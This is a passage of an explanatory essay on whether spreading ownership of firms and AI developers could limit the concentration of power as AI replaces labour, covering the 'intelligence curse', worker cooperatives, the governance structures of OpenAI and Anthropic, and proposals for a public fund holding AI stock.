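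If firms cut jobs mainly by not hiring, job seekers would notice sooner than employees. In the Groundwork Collaborative poll, 41% of unemployed workers said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of people with jobs. Some of the unemployed may be blaming AI for the effects of a weak job market. But if firms are cutting jobs this way, the people who lose most will have no shares in those firms, no vote and no current pay to bargain over.

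## Whether different ownership could limit the concentration of power

Some writers fear that advanced AI could leave most people in the same position as those whom firms never hire. If firms and governments can get their work done without people, they lose much of their reason to pay the public or listen to it. Power would then become concentrated, with a few people or organisations controlling decisions that were once spread among many.

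Changing who owns firms seems like a natural way to limit the concentration of power, because an owner's rights don't depend on her being useful. A shareholder receives dividends even if she does no work for the firm. But this could fail if people own the wrong firms, or if they receive income without control.

### When nobody needs people's work

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their people badly. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to provide schools, roads and courts, because educated people in a working economy pay more tax. One funded by oil has less reason to, since it mainly needs the oil field and enough soldiers to guard it. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most work to have a similar effect on governments and firms. Both would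 get their output from AI and the computers that run it, so spending money on ordinary people would bring them little in return.

Suppose a government raises 100 a year in taxes, of which workers pay 70 and companies pay 30. A long general strike would cost it most of its income. AI then takes over most jobs, and the government raises 120, of which workers pay 15 and five AI companies pay 21 each. The government has more revenue than before, but it would now lose more if one of the five companies moved abroad than if everyone who still has a job stopped working.

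Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without anyone planning it. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and paying customers, and governments need officials and soldiers, who could refuse an order. Each time AI replaces one of these groups, a check on power disappears, even if the replacement is sensible on its own. These losses can also reinforce one another across society. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying that speeds up its adoption.

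After presenting their model in which AI favours central ownership, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how economic power turns into political power. Large firms have more at stake in any one law and more money to spend on influencing it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research suggesting that US policy already follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. AI companies also shape what people read when they search or ask for a summary. AI could affect politics more slowly through education, which is associated with stable democracy. If AI makes some skills less valuable, people may invest less in learning them, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this effect as an open question. In their view, whether centralisation harms politics depends less on centralisation itself than on whether the powerful are accountable to anyone.

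All of this depends on AI replacing most labour, which it has not done. Danish workplaces had no measurable loss of jobs two years after ChatGPT, and nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment. But that evidence concerns AI that helps people with some of their tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do nearly all of them.

Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument. Rich democracies don't need their labour, yet pensions are usually the largest item of social spending, because older people vote and younger people expect to grow old. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and that the state still relies on people to pay out the pensions. No democracy has yet existed in which the state needed hardly anyone's labour, so there is no historical test of whether votes would be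 enough on their own.

### Money without votes, and votes without leverage

Ownership combines a residual claim with residual control, and a policy can hand out one without the other. Dividends without votes would spread money but leave recipients dependent on whoever sets the amount. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The dividend became a leading issue in the next election for governor, but the state still hasn't gone back to its old formula. People who held only a claim to the money, with no say over the government or the fund, would have had even less chance of restoring it.

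Votes can also be weaker than they look. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its full legal control of the company to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. They had no right to choose the board, but the company would have been worth little without them.

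So workers who were hard to replace prevailed over the board's legal control. If AI could have done the research, the same letter would have had much less effect, and the board would probably have won. Formal rights within a firm therefore become more important as the firm depends less on its workers, provided that courts enforce those rights. A state has no higher court above it, so citizens' votes hold only because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and AI might also do those jobs. This suggests that spreading ownership could protect people only as long as the political system it depends on still works.

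### Owning the firms that use AI

A cooperative member keeps her vote even if a machine can do her job. Take the ten-member cooperative from earlier sections, with revenue of 1,000,000 and other costs of 300,000, and suppose that an AI system costing 100,000 a year does all the work. The members could stay at home and receive 60,000 each. In a shareholder corporation, the same 600,000 would go to the investors and the ten workers would need other jobs. (If every rival automates too and prices fall by 60%, there is nothing left for the members either.)

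Independent ownership also spreads decisions across more people. Fifty café owners can each decide whether to record their staff for AI training, how many people to employ and which political causes to support, while a chain makes those decisions once for all its cafés. Small firms can also lobby through trade associations, but they have to agree on what to ask for. Some political theorists, following Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), expect people who vote at work to take a larger part in politics, which would counter the loss of civic skills that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. Cooperative members who take one another's losses into account also have less reason to cut jobs, so more people would stay in work and keep some bargaining power.

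However, only about one in 8,500 private-sector employees in the United States works in a cooperative. Owner-operated businesses are far more common, but most people who work in small firms are employees without a share or a vote.

A larger problem is that the firms that use AI don't control it. If a thousand cooperatives rent the same model, each can vote on how to use it, but the developer decides what to charge, which uses to block and whether to keep the model available, all without owning a share in any of them. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, reports that companies released 108 notable models in 2023 and universities only 28. Most foundation models were openly available, and a firm that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it without anyone's permission. But the most prominent models were available only under licence.

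Danish farmers solved a similar problem by owning their creameries together, and firms that use AI could in principle own a developer together. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, points out that the Visa payment network also began as a cooperative of the banks that used it, and that local newspapers set up the Associated Press as a cooperative too. Visa later switched to investor ownership.

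The main obstacle is the cost of training AI models. Furendal cites estimates that training Google's Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017, while its Gemini Ultra model cost around $190 million in 2023. If all the cooperative workers in the United States, about 16,000 people by the highest estimate, had split the cost of Gemini Ultra, each would have paid about $12,000 for a model that was soon out of date.

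### When cooperatives hire people who can't vote

As cooperatives succeed, they also tend to replace members with employees. The economist Avner Ben-Ner explained in 1984 that when a member of a profitable cooperative retires, the others earn more if they replace her with an employee. Suppose the ten-member cooperative earns 100,000 on top of everyone's pay, so each member gets 10,000. If two members retire and the cooperative replaces them with employees at 70,000, the same pay members draw, the remaining eight get 12,500 each. If this continues until only two members are left, they get 50,000 each, and the firm divides its gains as the professional partnership in the earlier example did.

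Mondragon, the Basque group described earlier, shows how this can happen on a large scale. Its cooperatives set up or bought subsidiaries, many of them abroad, to be near customers such as carmakers and to compete on cost. Most workers in the foreign subsidiaries are ordinary employees, without a vote in the parent cooperative or a share in its surplus.

The difference mattered when Fagor Electrodomésticos, the group's household appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013. Mondragon arranged jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement for most of the Basque members. Workers in Fagor's foreign factories had no such protection. Mondragon's members have sometimes tried to reverse the trend. In 2009, members of Eroski, its supermarket chain, voted to open membership to employees of subsidiaries, although the financial crisis delayed much of the plan.

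AI could lead to the same result even if the cooperative hires no employees. If two members retire and a system costing 20,000 a year does their work, the remaining eight share a gain of 120,000, or 15,000 each. No member loses a job, so none has a reason to vote against it. After enough retirements, two or three people might control a business that once had ten voters. The one-member, one-vote rule protects existing members but not the young people the cooperative never admits.

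Members could also sell the cooperative. If an investor offered 6 million for the fully automated cooperative that earns 600,000 a year, a member close to retirement would probably take her 600,000 share of the price and leave. Indivisible reserves like those in Italy make a sale less tempting.

### Who owns the AI developers

The firms that use AI depend on a few suppliers, so who owns those suppliers may matter more for the concentration of power than who owns the firms. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions, but in different ways.

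OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a US legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had 47%. These percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has raised a great deal more money. The foundation's power doesn't depend on how much stock it holds, because it has a separate right to appoint and remove all the corporation's directors. But in 2025 largely the same people ran both organizations, since nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

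Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, including some that carry only votes and some that carry only a share of profits. The table shows how votes and profits were divided after the sale. The percentages come from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) and from Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, except for the public buyers' share, which is calculated from the number of shares sold.

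| Holder | Share of the stock | Say in running the company |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 12.6% | 50.1% of general votes, through one special share; this normally decides three of the seven board seats |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects the other four directors |
| Amazon | 14.6% | No vote |
| Google | 13.4% | No vote |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 6.5% | No vote |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | A part of the remaining 49.9% of general votes |

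Earlier investors, employees and others hold the rest. The founders' special share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own stock, which would not affect their votes on this share.

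The trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. In October its four members included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The members choose their own successors and the majority of Anthropic's board, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

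An advantage of this arrangement is that outside shareholders can't vote to stop the founders from moving more slowly when safety requires it. In their letter to investors, the founders say they want that freedom even if it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The drawback is that seven founders and a handful of trustees make decisions that affect millions of people. Vonk concludes that governments are the only outside check left. Delaware law requires the directors to consider the people the company affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

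Suppliers have a different kind of influence, because a firm that needs chips every day has to pay attention to the companies that make them, whether or not they can vote. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI of their own. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public offering. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but adds that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

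### A few thousand very rich employees

Employee ownership would seem to spread this power more widely, and Anthropic's staff already hold large stakes. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that they held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $235 billion. The company had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average would be about $44 million each, although former employees probably hold part of the total. One estimate puts as many as 2,800 people above $10 million and 600 above $100 million.

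These holdings give employees income but little control, much as an ESOP does, though the sums here are far larger. Employees' special class of stock carries a vote on only a few matters, and any ordinary shares they own are part of the 49.9% that the founders can outvote.

If Anthropic became a cooperative with one vote for each of its 5,300 members, seven people could no longer decide every general vote. Power would spread within the company, but the company would still belong to only about as many people as live in a small town. The wealth would be concentrated too. Divided among all 340 million Americans, $235 billion would be a one-time payment of about $700 each.

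The employees' interests also differ from the public's. Suppose the company could avoid a serious risk by delaying a model, and the delay would cut its share price by a tenth. An employee with $44 million in stock would lose $4.4 million, while everyone else would get most of the benefit. The Collective Intelligence Project favours giving staff more power, but it warns that employees can't necessarily be relied on to serve the public when the rewards for a small elite are so large.

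Employees know things that outsiders don't and can object early. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends committees that include support and testing staff as well as elite engineers. It also describes how Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten times the normal votes when it went public in 2021. Staff could be a useful check on founders, but they are a weak check on the industry because the staff of every developer gain when AI spreads faster. Their influence may not last either. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and a developer that succeeds at that will need fewer of the people who can now pressure it by walking out.

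### Cooperatives, trusts and public ownership

Anthropic's share sales weaken what once looked like the decisive objection to a worker-controlled AI developer, that workers could not supply enough money. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sales, which would have cost its 5,300 employees $22 million each if they had put it up themselves. But investors supplied that money for shares with little or no control, and a cooperative that sold only non-voting stock would, on paper, be asking for something similar. Investors might still trust 5,300 voting employees less than they trust seven founders with a record of success, especially if the employees could vote to raise their own pay at the expense of profit. Anthropic's founders have a large stake in the profits and so share some of the investors' interests.

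Other proposals take control away from people who profit. In a perpetual purpose trust, an entity with a fixed mission owns the company and no individual can sell it. The clothing company Patagonia now works this way. A narrower option, the "golden share", lets an outside organisation block specific decisions that violate the mission. The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests rotating councils of experts and members of the public, possibly with a seat on the board. It notes that mission-based structures can fail. The online marketplace Etsy stopped pursuing public benefit status under pressure from investors.

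Furendal reviews the options for public ownership. Governments could fund research directly, as the United States did for the Apollo programme, or offer prizes for models that anyone may then use. They could provide a "public option", a government-backed AI service that competes with private ones at a fixed price. They could also reward start-ups for organising as cooperatives, buy shares through a public fund, or nationalise developers outright. A public option would most help cooperatives and small firms that depend on a few suppliers, because they could switch to it if a private developer raised its price or changed its terms.

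One common argument for collective ownership is that AI developers trained their models on text, pictures and records produced by millions of people, so it is fair for those people to share in the proceeds. Furendal accepts part of this argument but sees a problem with paying everyone for their data. An artist whose style a model copies can point to her contribution, but any one person's ordinary data is worth almost nothing until it is combined with everyone else's. He finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it is about power, because private control of AI could threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy.

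Changing who owns an AI developer might not remove the pressure to race. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI development in directions that conflict with safety. They want to treat AI as a commons in an economy that no longer aims at endless growth. A cooperative developer that fell a year behind its rivals would lose customers and then staff, so its members would often vote as investors would.

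### A public fund that owns AI stock

The proposal with the most political support is a public fund. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants to create one through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and an independent commission would oversee it. He estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion (Newsday, 2026). Such funds usually invest surplus state revenue (Schena, 2026), but this one would start with stock that companies had to hand over.

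OpenAI has proposed a milder version, a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly. According to Fortune (2026), companies would give the shares voluntarily, and some in the industry expected between 1% and 5%. Sanders's fund would receive voting shares as well.

The table compares what each could pay. It assumes that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, as Sanders's figure implies, that the stock earns 5% a year, and that the fund pays all of those earnings to 340 million people.

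| Size of the public stake | Fund per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $410 | $20 |
| 5% | $2,060 | $100 |
| 50% | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Even the largest stake would replace very little of a $70,000 salary. It would pay much more if AI companies took over a large part of the economy, which is when people would need it most. The fund therefore makes more sense as insurance than it does on today's figures alone.

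Many Americans support public ownership of AI companies. In a June 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support was still 64% when people learned that Sanders was behind the proposal (InvestmentNews, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). In a separate survey by JUST Capital, a US non-profit, 65% said that everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth of AI companies. Stanciuc notes that question wording affects the answers. Support would also be harder to maintain after a campaign about the transfer's costs.

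### What could go wrong with public ownership

A one-time transfer takes half the value from present shareholders, but people who buy afterwards pay a price that already reflects it, so in theory new investment shouldn't suffer as long as buyers believe the government won't do it again. If they see a 20% chance of a second transfer of half their shares, their expected loss is 10%, and they will pay only 100 for a stake they would otherwise value at about 111. Developers that rely on outside money for computing would then build less, and foreign rivals would not have the same handicap. Some people who worry about the speed of AI development would welcome the slowdown. Others would say that it moves the concentration of power to another country.

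A public fund that held shares without votes would spread income but not change who controls the companies. Voting shares would give the fund only as much control as the companies' own rules allow. Even if the public held every ordinary voting share in Anthropic, it would have 49.9% of general votes, and Anthropic's trust would still choose most of the directors. To give the government control, a law would have to override the company's charter as well as take its stock.

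If the state owned AI companies, the people in government would gain power over systems that many citizens use to find information. Furendal warns that where a state isn't under democratic control, a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership. A government could press an AI company it controlled to answer political questions in its favour or to withhold service from opponents. An independent commission would make this harder, but politicians would probably appoint its members.

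Owning the companies would also give the state a reason to regulate them less strictly. A fund with $7 trillion in AI stock would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American, if a safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth. Norway limits this conflict by barring its oil fund from holding more than 10% of any one company's voting shares. The same limit on an AI fund would keep politicians from running the companies and leave the founders in charge.

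Using a fund to escape the intelligence curse could also recreate part of the problem, because a government can collect income from AI stock, like income from oil, without needing its citizens' work. A 5% return on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, around 7% of what the US federal government now raises, so for now the government would still depend on taxpayers. That share would grow if AI replaced most labour, which is the case that worries Drago and Laine.

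Norway avoided the resource curse, and Drago and Laine credit its strong institutions, which predated the oil. That suggests setting up any fund early and paying the money directly to citizens so that governments can't rely on it. Alaska did pay people directly, but its constitution protects the fund's capital and not the dividend, so a governor was able to halve the dividend with one veto. A constitutional right to the payment would be harder to take away, though it would still need courts and officials willing to uphold it.
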